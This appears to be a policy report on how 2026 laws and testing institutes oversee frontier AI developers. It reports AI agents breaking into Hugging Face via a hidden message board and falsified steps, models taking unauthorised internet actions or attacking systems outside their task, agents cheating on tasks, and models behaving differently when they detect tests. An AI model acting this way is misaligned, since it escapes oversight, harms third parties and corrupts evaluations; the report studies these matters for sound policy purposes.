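| Who is covered | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | As in California | As in California | All providers of general-purpose models; more duties for systemic risk |
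| Published | Safety framework; a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments | As in California, with a more detailed framework | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training content; summaries of safety documents only where needed to manage risk |
| Given in confidence | Incident reports; summaries of risk assessments for internal use | As in California | As in California | Safety framework and model reports; technical documents on request |
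| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Internal use | Framework must address it; summaries every three months by default | As in California, on a schedule the state agrees to | As in California | Risk duties cover the model's whole life, with no separate report |
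| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to check | No audits or inspections | No audits or inspections, but an office that can write new rules | Yearly audit by a firm the developer hires | Officials can demand documents, test models and order a recall |

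A company with $10 billion in annual revenue could owe up to $300 million under the AI Act. Its first violation in any of the three states would cost it at most $1 million, or 0.01% of its revenue. Smaller developers must also report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but the states' main penalties apply only to large developers.

Small differences in wording could matter more than the fines. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic in its framework, while the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. The New York act also creates an office inside the state's financial regulator, funded by the large developers. The office's power to add reporting requirements by rule may prove the most useful provision in any of the state laws, because the legislature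 didn't have to predict in 2026 what regulators would need to ask later.

### What the companies can still leave out

The companies in the 2025 transparency index disclosed least about their training data, their training compute and what happens after release. SB 53 doesn't require disclosure of any of these, though another Californian law requires an outline of the training data. SB 53 requires frameworks and summaries of risk assessments, and developers can use a system card as the report on a new model. The legislature acknowledged in the law's preamble that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, but it was worried that not all of them reported consistently or said enough.

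SB 53 therefore does most to stop a company from falling behind its rivals on disclosure or abandoning it. A large developer must publish its report before or when it releases the model. Publishing a model card weeks late, as Google and xAI did in 2025, would now probably break the law. A card with little detail might still comply. The bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and simply requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

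European law requires AI companies to publish a summary of their training content, but many have been slow to comply. A year after the requirement took effect, the EU AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies that had neither published the summary nor joined its informal talks on compliance, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some may still have had time to comply, since models already on the market in August 2025 have a later deadline.

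### Trust but verify

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) set out the idea behind the state laws, "trust but verify", in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom requested in September 2024. They used cases from consumer products and energy to argue that policy should draw on the companies' expertise but also needs robust ways to check their safety claims independently. Their main instruments were public information, third-party evaluation and whistleblower protection. They also favoured legal safe harbours for outside evaluators, so that a company couldn't easily sue someone for testing its model. They did not endorse any particular bill.

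Singer, Ziosi and colleagues described in November 2026 how disclosure is supposed to work under SB 53. Companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies verify the companies' claims. The evidence should then help legislators write better laws and so ease the dilemma between acting too early and waiting too long. Singer and colleagues expect California's first decisions, such as how much detail to require in a framework and how to sort incident reports, to shape the system for years.

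SB 53 provides for the trust much more fully than for the verification. It does help with checking in a few ways:

- A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and a large one may not do so about whether it follows its framework.
- If it redacts a published document, it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.
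- Members of the public can report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.
- Some employees can take their concerns to the attorney general.

Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of risk assessments, not the tests themselves. The law gives no official the right to inspect a company, question its staff or run its model. Developers' frameworks must describe their approach to using outside assessors, but the law doesn't require developers to hire any. The ban on misleading statements exempts those made reasonably and in good faith, so it would not have applied to an honest mistake such as one OpenAI could have made on July 18 about its own agents.

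Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) concludes that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group was campaigning for a stricter federal law, but its reading of SB 53 is fair. An attorney general who sues a developer can obtain documents through the court, but first needs a reason to sue. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues view SB 53 much more favourably, but they also think California must strengthen its system for evaluating models.

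### Which incidents must a company report?

The incident rules look strict until one reads the definition, which is nearly identical in all three states. A "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
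4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

Only the fourth item could apply to the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI's agents injured nobody and did far less than the $1 billion in damage that would make it catastrophic. The agents used a hidden message board and falsified some of their steps, but a lawyer could dispute whether this deceived OpenAI and whether it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The breach of the Australian Medicare portal fits the definition even less well, because there is little sign that the model deceived OpenAI. The law may therefore not have required OpenAI to report the two best-known AI incidents of 2026.

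If California's rule had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovering the breach to report it. Its security team had documented the breach by August 12, so the report would have been due by August 27, two weeks before the company emailed Services Australia. Under a 72-hour rule like New York's, it would have been due by August 15. But under California's rule, the report would have gone to a state emergency office. SB 53 lets that office pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments.

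Outsiders can't easily tell how often companies have filed reports under SB 53, because it exempts both the incident reports and the summaries on internal use from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish its first anonymised totals by January 1, 2027. New York's first report is due a year later, and Illinois's by January 2029. These totals will be hard to interpret, since a total of zero could mean that nothing serious happened, that the legal definition of an incident was too narrow, or that the companies didn't notice the incidents.

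### Auditors in Illinois

Illinois goes furthest of the states in checking what developers report, because it requires independent audits. Neither California nor New York does, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), describes the audit requirement as a move from making companies document their processes to making them show that the processes work.

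The engrossed text of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the governor's signature, gives auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. Auditors must assess the developer's internal controls, explain any material departure from the rules and describe their own method. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

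The audit covers compliance, though, not safety, so a company whose framework sets the danger threshold too high can still pass.

The auditor's independence is also limited. The developer and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can choose a different one the next year. Gujarat's factories also chose and paid their auditors, with poor results.

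The state may see less than the auditor does. The engrossed bill lets the emergency agency and the attorney general obtain the audit report on request, but with the redactions it permits the developer to make. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public records requests, so the drafters may have expected officials to obtain one, but the bill gives them no clear right to it. Officials in Illinois could therefore come to depend on the auditor much as officials elsewhere depend on the developer. This is still an improvement, because the auditor has seen the evidence and has less to lose than the developer from an unfavourable finding.

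### Brussels starts asking

In Europe the checking falls to public officials. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to take three steps against the provider of a general-purpose model:

1. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can require documents and any further information it needs to judge whether the provider complies.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk.
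3. Under Article 93, it can order the provider to comply or reduce a risk, and it can restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission can also fine a provider that refuses access for an evaluation, whereas none of the state laws lets officials test a model without the developer's agreement. However, the Commission was still building its own secure test environments in September, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

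The Commission used the first of these powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to August 24, while Mondaq gives August 29. The public probably first heard of the requests on the later date, a Saturday, since Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen posted about them on LinkedIn that weekend (Boursorama, *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, 2026).

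Mondaq distinguishes two sets of requests. One asked about safety, security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release, and Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that it went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other asked the 30 or more companies with missing training summaries about copyright and transparency. Several news reports presented the requests as a response to the summer's hacking incidents, which is only partly right. The large number in the headlines is also a poor guide to how many companies had to explain their safety work.

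In September a Commission spokesman raised the possibility of recalling models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes him as telling providers to "get their house in order" and says it is new for a recall to be mentioned publicly in connection with specific incidents. A month later, Arab 48 reported that the Commission was still reviewing the companies' replies. The Commission had not named the companies that received its requests, and a request does not imply that a company broke any rule.

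The threat of a recall gives a company a strong reason to answer properly, but officials can recall only models that are on the European market, and the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was not. The requests also start from documents that the companies write. The Commission will learn most if it compares the answers, asks about the differences and tests a model when the answers don't make sense.

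### Going around the company

An employee can tell officials things the company left out of its reports. This matters most for tests the company ran but didn't publish, since an employee who ran one knows it took place.

SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send the employee monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any who are accused.

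The protection has some force in court. An employee who sues has to show that speaking up probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that employees in California can bring such cases themselves and recover their legal fees, although only the attorney general can seek the law's civil penalties.

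Illinois copies most of this and also lets employees report to the state's emergency agency. California's SB 53 already requires the anonymous channel and monthly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents them as Illinois additions. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, so employees there have to rely on general employment law.

Both states define a covered employee as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This clearly includes a safety researcher, but it may not include an engineer who maintains a software store and notices that agents are leaving one another notes there. The states' general whistleblower laws still protect other employees who report a violation, but that engineer might have seen something alarming that broke no law. Outside evaluators such as METR's staff, who may see much of a developer's internal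 evidence, are not obviously employees. The EU's whistleblower directive also covers contractors and the self-employed.

Whistleblowers can't fill every gap. They can only report problems they know about, and at first nobody at OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach. They also have to reach an official who can understand the problem. Even so, a tip that identifies the right document could save an attorney general months of guessing, and protecting the people who give such tips costs the state very little.

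### Objections to disclosure laws

Developers' most common complaint is that disclosure gives away trade secrets. That is a good reason to keep some details from the public, and all three state laws already allow redactions for trade secrets and keep the most sensitive reports confidential. Companies make the redactions themselves and no official has to approve them, which is a more serious problem. Illinois's auditors will see the full text from 2028. Until then, someone who doubts a redaction in a company's framework has little evidence for judging it except the company's own description of it.

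The security objection is harder to answer. A regulator that collects details of many companies' safeguards becomes an attractive target, and a small state office may protect them less well than a frontier developer would. The laws reduce this danger by requiring summaries and limiting which officials can read them. Illinois also lets a developer make auditors read documents on the developer's premises and restrict the notes they take. Each precaution makes the evidence harder to check. For most purposes, reading on the premises seems the best compromise, since an official can see a complete test record without the state storing it. But this works only if the official has enough time and can bring colleagues who understand the records.

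Other critics expect disclosure laws to produce a lot of paperwork and little insight. SB 53 gives them some grounds, because it penalises a company for breaking its own framework, so the company can protect itself by promising less. A framework that says "we consider a range of evaluations" is almost impossible to violate. The law partly counters this by requiring a large developer to publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days, so critics can at least see when a promise is weakened. Even a dull document can be useful later, as an earlier system card was to critics of Anthropic's employee survey.

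The objection I would weigh most heavily is that these duties mostly cover what a company has chosen to measure.

SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" of the catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. The developer must still describe in its framework how it assesses that risk, and must follow the framework, but it decides what to test for and how often. The AI Act does better because it requires evaluations of models with systemic risk and lets the Commission run tests that the provider didn't think of or preferred to avoid. New York's office could use its rulemaking power to ask companies which tests they planned, which they ran and which they dropped.

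Incident reporting has the same weakness, since a company can report only what it finds. OpenAI found the Medicare breach when it searched its old logs. A developer that never did such a search would have had nothing to report, and its record would have looked better. If officials count incidents without asking how each company looks for them, they will penalise the companies that look hardest.

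## Can governments test frontier models themselves?

Disclosure laws mostly cover what a company has chosen to measure. A government that runs its own tests can look for things the company never looked for, or found but didn't report. Britain has shown that this can work. In 2026 its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published important findings about models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But in September Anthropic released a model without showing it to the institute first, and no British law required the company to show it.

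### What a testing institute does

The work has four stages:

1. **Access.** The institute agrees with the developer which version it will test, for how long, and with which safeguards on or off.
2. **Tests.** Its staff write questions and build simulated computer networks for a model to attack, known as cyber ranges.
3. **Elicitation.** They give the model tools, instructions and enough computing power to show its full ability.
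4. **Reporting.** They tell the developer, ministers or the public what they found.

Elicitation can be expensive. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) describes UK AISI tests that allowed a model 2.5 million tokens per task. The institute has used up to 100 million in other experiments, and it thinks recent models would do better with more. A low limit makes models easier to compare, but it understates what a patient attacker could get out of them.

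Agents are harder to test than chatbots. Sayash Kapoor, who studies AI evaluation, told the Associated Press, in a story carried by N+, that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even on tasks as simple as booking a flight. A tester who checks only whether the agent booked the right flight can miss an enormous mistake it made along the way. Testers have to examine every step, so an institute needs people who can read transcripts well.

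### What British testers found in 2026

In April UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had decided not to release generally. The model completed "The Last Ones", a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, in 3 of 10 attempts. Shah reports that a newer checkpoint, which the institute tested a month later, completed it in 6 of 10. The newer checkpoint was also the first model to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

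With only ten attempts, the newer version would have come out at least that far ahead by luck nearly one time in five, even if the two versions were equally able. The results from the second range make it more likely that the improvement is real. But neither range has defenders watching for intruders, so the results don't show that Mythos could break into a well-guarded company.

Even so, officials needed the April result, because some people had dismissed Anthropic's warnings about Mythos as marketing. The institute's tests supported the company's main claim, that the model was a real advance in hacking ability. They also helped the institute correct its November 2025 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can handle was doubling every eight months, which it had shortened to 4.7 months by May. The institute could not have bought access to the model, so Anthropic had to grant it,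 and had to do so again for the newer checkpoint.

In August the institute reported that a later model, Mythos 5, had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. According to Dünya's *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı*, Anthropic explained that the model's safeguards had been deliberately removed for the test and that it had been given internet access. An ordinary customer would therefore be unlikely to see the same behaviour, though the conditions do resemble some internal use. Government testers also need good containment of their own, because a model can do real damage during their tests too.

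The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a simulated attack on software that other people rely on, although nobody had asked it to and the targets were outside its task. That percentage means little on its own because it depends on how the testers designed the scenario, but an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the same in only 6.3% of runs. Officials can learn from the comparison that the newer model was much more likely to exceed its instructions in this setting.

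The institute published that result on September 28, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra. Testing before release helps the developer and perhaps ministers, but the public may still have to wait for the results.

### Three testing bodies compared

NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes UK AISI as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models. The American centre, CAISI, receives about an eighth as much funding, according to ABC News. The EU AI Office is harder to compare with either, because it also writes guidance, enforces rules and promotes European AI.

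| | UK AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, by its own count | A very small team without a permanent head | More than 125 in 2025, including lawyers, economists and administrators |
| Money | About $80 million a year | $10 million a year | No separate testing budget; the Commission offered about €9 million for outside technical help in 2025 |
| Basis for access | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements and a voluntary scheme under Executive Order 14409 | Law, with fines for refusal |
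| Time before release | Whatever the developer agrees to | Up to 30 days under the order, for models that meet a classified standard | No fixed period |
| What it publishes | Results for named models, research, letters to ministers | Guidance; it has stopped publishing test reports | Guidance and rules |

No institute yet has both a legal right to test models and a good record of testing them. The EU has the strongest legal right, but there is little public record of it testing any models. Britain has a good record of testing, though it has no legal right to test.

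The American allowance of 30 days contains about 21 working days. That just meets the 20 recommended by a voluntary standard among evaluators, if the developer grants the full period and testers can start on the first day. The period also ends before the first release to selected partners. This is better than a deadline tied to general sale, because partners may have a powerful model for weeks before the public does.

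### How Britain lost access and regained it

On September 1 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 went on general sale with safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1, which had looser safeguards, went only to vetted users, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had not let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release, although similar American organisations had been able to. It was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model.

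UK AISI could still have tried Fable 5.1, as any customer could. That would have been a fair way to test the safeguards, but it would not have tested the underlying model well, because a blocked request reveals very little about what the model could have done. The British government's testers could not examine the model's most dangerous abilities, even though the same underlying model was on sale in Britain.

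The institute wrote in a letter that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. Anthropic may have had little choice, because in June the US government had temporarily restricted exports of the previous versions, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

Later in September the problem seemed to spread. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relays a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until American officials had reviewed them. The request covered the models launched on September 22, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, American officials either reviewed Astra before the British tested it or made an exception.

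In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit calls this a reversal of the American policy and reports that Narayan said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped bring ministers and technology executives together. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. When reporters asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

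The American government had a reasonable case for testing first. Sharing a model with its safeguards off is dangerous, and each additional recipient creates another chance of theft. But Americans also lose information when the British can't test, because UK AISI publishes results about American models and the American centre currently doesn't.

Britain hasn't since made testing compulsory. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. He wants a G20 agreement in 2027 that lets independent experts check that developers are managing their risks. Until governments agree on one and enforce it, a developer can still decline to be tested.

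### The American centre

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023, inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test models before release. Later that year the institute and its British counterpart published joint test results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, so the US has shown that it can test frontier models and publish the results.

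The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and gave it its current name, which includes "Super Intelligence," in 2026. Its first director left in February 2025. Collin Burns and Chris Fall each led the centre briefly in 2026, and the head of NIST has since run it as well as NIST. In October, Reuters, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior officials to the White House, which would be a serious loss for such a small body.

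The centre also stopped publishing reports on how safely particular models performed, and in August Congress began asking why. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests that at least one developer sees some advantage in a capable public tester. The centre may still be testing models, but outsiders can't judge the quality of work it doesn't publish.

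The centre still publishes advice. On October 16 it joined the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA in issuing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions. According to the National Law Review's summary, developers should assume that agents will find weaknesses in their controls, keep logs that agents can't alter, and investigate similar agents after an incident. They should also notify the owners of any systems their agents compromised, and voluntarily tell the centre and the NSA about near misses.

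This guidance is sensible and could give the centre evidence about internal models that it would otherwise never see, but general advice doesn't show how a particular model behaved.

The government's testing plans are mostly secret too. CBS News (2026) reported that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it by September 10. The case for secrecy is much weaker for a general testing procedure than for the classified hacking tests under Executive Order 14409.

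### Should testers be close to political leaders?

Critics fear that the centre's informal reporting to the White House will soften its findings. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, told the Associated Press that the administration treats model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy. In his view, this pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The president's new Super Intelligence Force supports his point, since the director of national intelligence leads it and the Pentagon's chief technology officer is a member.

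The centre would benefit from the prominence and money that closeness to the president might bring. A warning also does little good if it goes unread in the Commerce Department.

British experience gives this view some support. On November 29 UK AISI wrote to Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, though it said it was highly uncertain about this. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes UK AISI's judgement that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". The next day Burnham repeated the warning to a parliamentary committee and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

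The institute's letter also became public, at the prime minister's request. Burnham had quoted its uncertainty along with its warning, and readers could check the rest of his account against the text. Publication is the main safeguard that the American arrangement lacks. It isn't a strong one in Britain, because Burnham agreed with the letter and nobody knows what he would have done with one that embarrassed him. A rule requiring the institute to publish its test results after a fixed delay, whether or not ministers like them, would be a stronger safeguard.

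Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, asked what government testing is for if officials also encourage companies to run their own evaluations or hire outsiders. One answer is that a public institute can run the same test on every company's models and doesn't need the companies' money. It can also draw on classified knowledge of what real attackers are trying to do, which few private evaluators can. But the public gets little of this benefit if the institute can't publish its results.

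### Where testers still depend on developers

Even a well-funded institute generally sees only the models a developer plans to release. UK AISI's agreements provide for access before deployment, so they may not cover a model that a company never intends to deploy. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on such a model. Models also change, as Mythos Preview did between its two tests, and a developer may be using a third version by the time an institute reports on the second.

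Access that depends on a developer's goodwill can also affect what an institute publishes. UK AISI embarrassed Anthropic with its August report on Mythos 5, and in September it did not receive Mythos 5.1. There is no evidence that the two events are connected, and the American restrictions are a more likely explanation. Still, its staff may worry about losing access the next time they draft a critical report. A legal right of access would remove that worry, but a larger budget would not.

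Pay limits what governments can do even when they have secure access to models. In 2025 UK AISI advertised senior research posts at up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for the British civil service. The main US federal pay scale ends just below $200,000. Frontier developers advertised research jobs at well over $300,000, excluding shares. Some people will accept less to do public work, and an institute can offer them early access to several companies' models, which no single developer can. But if they leave after two years, the institute has to keep training new testers.

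More testers would not settle what counts as safe enough. Martino Lena argues that additional experts still grade models against standards the providers set. A public institute can avoid this by choosing its own thresholds, but only if someone with political authority is willing to defend them.

### Hungary's proposal

In October 2026 Hungary circulated a discussion paper proposing an EU Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST), whose experts could join a developer's work while it was still building and testing a model. They would assess the risks and slow or stop development of a model they judged too dangerous, according to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026). Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, argued in December that voluntary commitments by developers are not enough.

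A team like this could see early checkpoints and internal models, which the current institutes mostly don't see. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* reports that Hungary also wants its evaluators to pass security checks beforehand. That would partly address the developers' objection that visitors might leak their secrets.

Jurisdiction is a harder problem. The leading Western developers do most of this work in the United States, where European officials can't inspect a company's offices on their own authority. The EU could make access a condition of selling in Europe. That would give it real leverage, but a company might respond by releasing its best models there late or not at all. The US government would probably object too. It wanted to review models before Britain, one of its closest intelligence partners, could test them, so it is unlikely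 to welcome a European team with the power to halt an American training run.

Finland and Estonia have suggested a less confrontational approach. Before a meeting of EU leaders on AI, they called for Europe to be able to evaluate the most advanced models independently and for investment in frontier models built in Europe. European officials could then learn from a developer in Europe. But each leading model would cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build, and Europe's testers would still need access to the American models.

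### How much capacity would be enough?

Published estimates of what good testing costs are scarce, and none is conclusive. Koivula and Tlaie's plan for an assessment fund comes closest. It would collect $10 million to $50 million a year from each leading company, or $40 million to $200 million a year from four. Britain's roughly $80 million falls within that range, while the American centre's whole budget would match the minimum for one company. However, the plan's figures are based on what companies could easily afford, not on a calculation of what good testing costs.

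The release calendar also gives a rough estimate of how many testers an institute would need. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI launched five models between them: Claude 5.1 in its two forms, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. If one team needed 20 working days to test each model, testing all five would take it 100 days. The month had only 22 working days, so an institute would need about five teams working in parallel. At ten people per team, that is 50 testers for two companies at their busiest. Closely related models could share some of the work, but the institute would also need staff to test models from Google and others, and to build new tests between releases.

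By this standard, UK AISI is large enough to cover the main releases if developers cooperate, although its staff also have research to do. CAISSI is almost certainly too small. Computing costs alone could use up its budget. METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 of free credits, and 25 investigations on that scale would consume the centre's entire annual budget, leaving nothing for salaries.

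Governments could also ask existing research centres to assess frontier models. The Federation of American Scientists names several federally funded candidates, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and defence contracts. Under the proposal, the centres would do the assessment and government agencies would make the final decision, much as outside assessors already examine cloud services before federal agencies use them. This would be quicker than building a large institute from scratch. But experience with weapons or conventional software doesn't make someone good at eliciting a language model's abilities, so the centres would need time to practise on frontier models before officials relied on their results.

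## Can independent researchers check developers from outside?

Universities, non-profits and private testers can also check what a company says about its product, and they sometimes notice what government tests miss. In the best-known case, a small university team did this by measuring the emissions of Volkswagen's diesel cars on the road. Independent researchers can do similar work on AI models sold to the public. But they usually need an account from the company they are checking, they can't see its internal models, and the company can ignore what they find.

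### The Volkswagen test

In 2012 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could be clean. Diesels in Europe were emitting several times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road, and the council hoped cars built for stricter American rules would do better. It hired a team at West Virginia University for about $69,387 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016, *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance*).

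Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) rented a Volkswagen Jetta and a BMW from agencies and got a Volkswagen Passat from a private owner. They put portable measuring equipment in the cars and drove them around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. In *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, they reported that the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW stayed at or below the limit except on a hilly route.

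Yet both Volkswagens passed in the California regulator's laboratory, emitting about half the permitted amount or less. The team had checked its portable equipment against the laboratory's instruments, so a faulty sensor couldn't explain the difference. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the cause was software that detected emissions tests and turned the full controls on only during tests. No American rule at the time required anyone to check passenger cars on the road.

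The researchers found the discrepancy but did not identify the software behind it. EPA (2015) credits them with raising the questions that led it and California to investigate. Volkswagen announced a recall in December 2014, but California retested repaired cars and found that they still emitted too much. The regulators then refused to certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company explained the excess emissions. Volkswagen engineers admitted the cheating on September 3, 2015, almost 16 months after the university's report.

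The study was possible because the cars were on sale, the measurements were cheap, and the researchers didn't need Volkswagen's consent. The table shows how far these conditions hold for AI models, including open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

| | Volkswagen diesel | Closed model on sale | Open-weight model | Internal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders get it? | Yes, by renting one | Yes, through an account | Yes | Only by invitation |
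| Can the company stop the test? | No | Yes, by closing the account | No | Yes |
| What does a test cost? | Under $70,000 for three cars | Little for short questions, much more for long agent tasks | The same, plus hardware to run the model | Depends on the company's help |
| Is there a legal limit to compare with? | Yes, in grams per mile | No | No | No |

The team testing cars could state that one emitted 35 times the legal limit, but no law specifies how often an AI model may give in to a request for help with a chemical weapon. American regulators also have no certificate for AI models that they could withhold.

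A closed model also stays on its developer's computers, so the company can see every question a tester sends, and using a private test partly reveals it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that both sides' secrets need protection. The company can also change the model after the test. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that developers often update their systems without giving outsiders renewed access.

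AI models that recognize they are being tested can behave somewhat like Volkswagen's software. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, notes that some models underperform or act more cooperatively under test. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, whereas a model may learn this behavior in training without anyone intending it. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge auditor, told Krywko that testers must find ways to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't think they are looking, as a road test would. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling ordinary use doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. The university team had a similar limitation because it tested cars that people were already driving.

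### What an account can show

Testers with ordinary black-box access can find large differences between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record run by an AI safety company, covers 78 model releases, and its test questions are private. One test measures how often agents cheat on 25 ordinary tasks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. An official could use that comparison without trusting either company's system card. However, a low rate might partly reflect a model's ability to recognise tests.

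Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) set out the limits of this kind of testing in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. One is that a tester can demonstrate a failure but can hardly rule one out. If a tester sends a model n randomly chosen requests and gets no dangerous answers, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 3,000 clean answers, it could be 1 in 1,000, or 10,000 dangerous answers in ten million requests. Attackers could see a higher rate, because they don't choose their requests at random.

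A tester with the model's weights can search for failures much more efficiently than one with only an account. With the weights, the tester can calculate how a small change to a request would affect the answer, and so move step by step towards a request that breaks the safeguards. Without them, the tester has to guess, or find such a request on another model and hope it also works on this one.

Casper and colleagues also point out that a black-box tester can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the model itself may have refused, or a separate filter may have blocked its answer. The difference matters because employees may use the model without the filter, and a thief who stole the weights could too. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that outside evaluators, including government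 institutes, mostly tested models with the safeguards on. UK AISI has since tested some models without them, but a university with an ordinary account can't do that.

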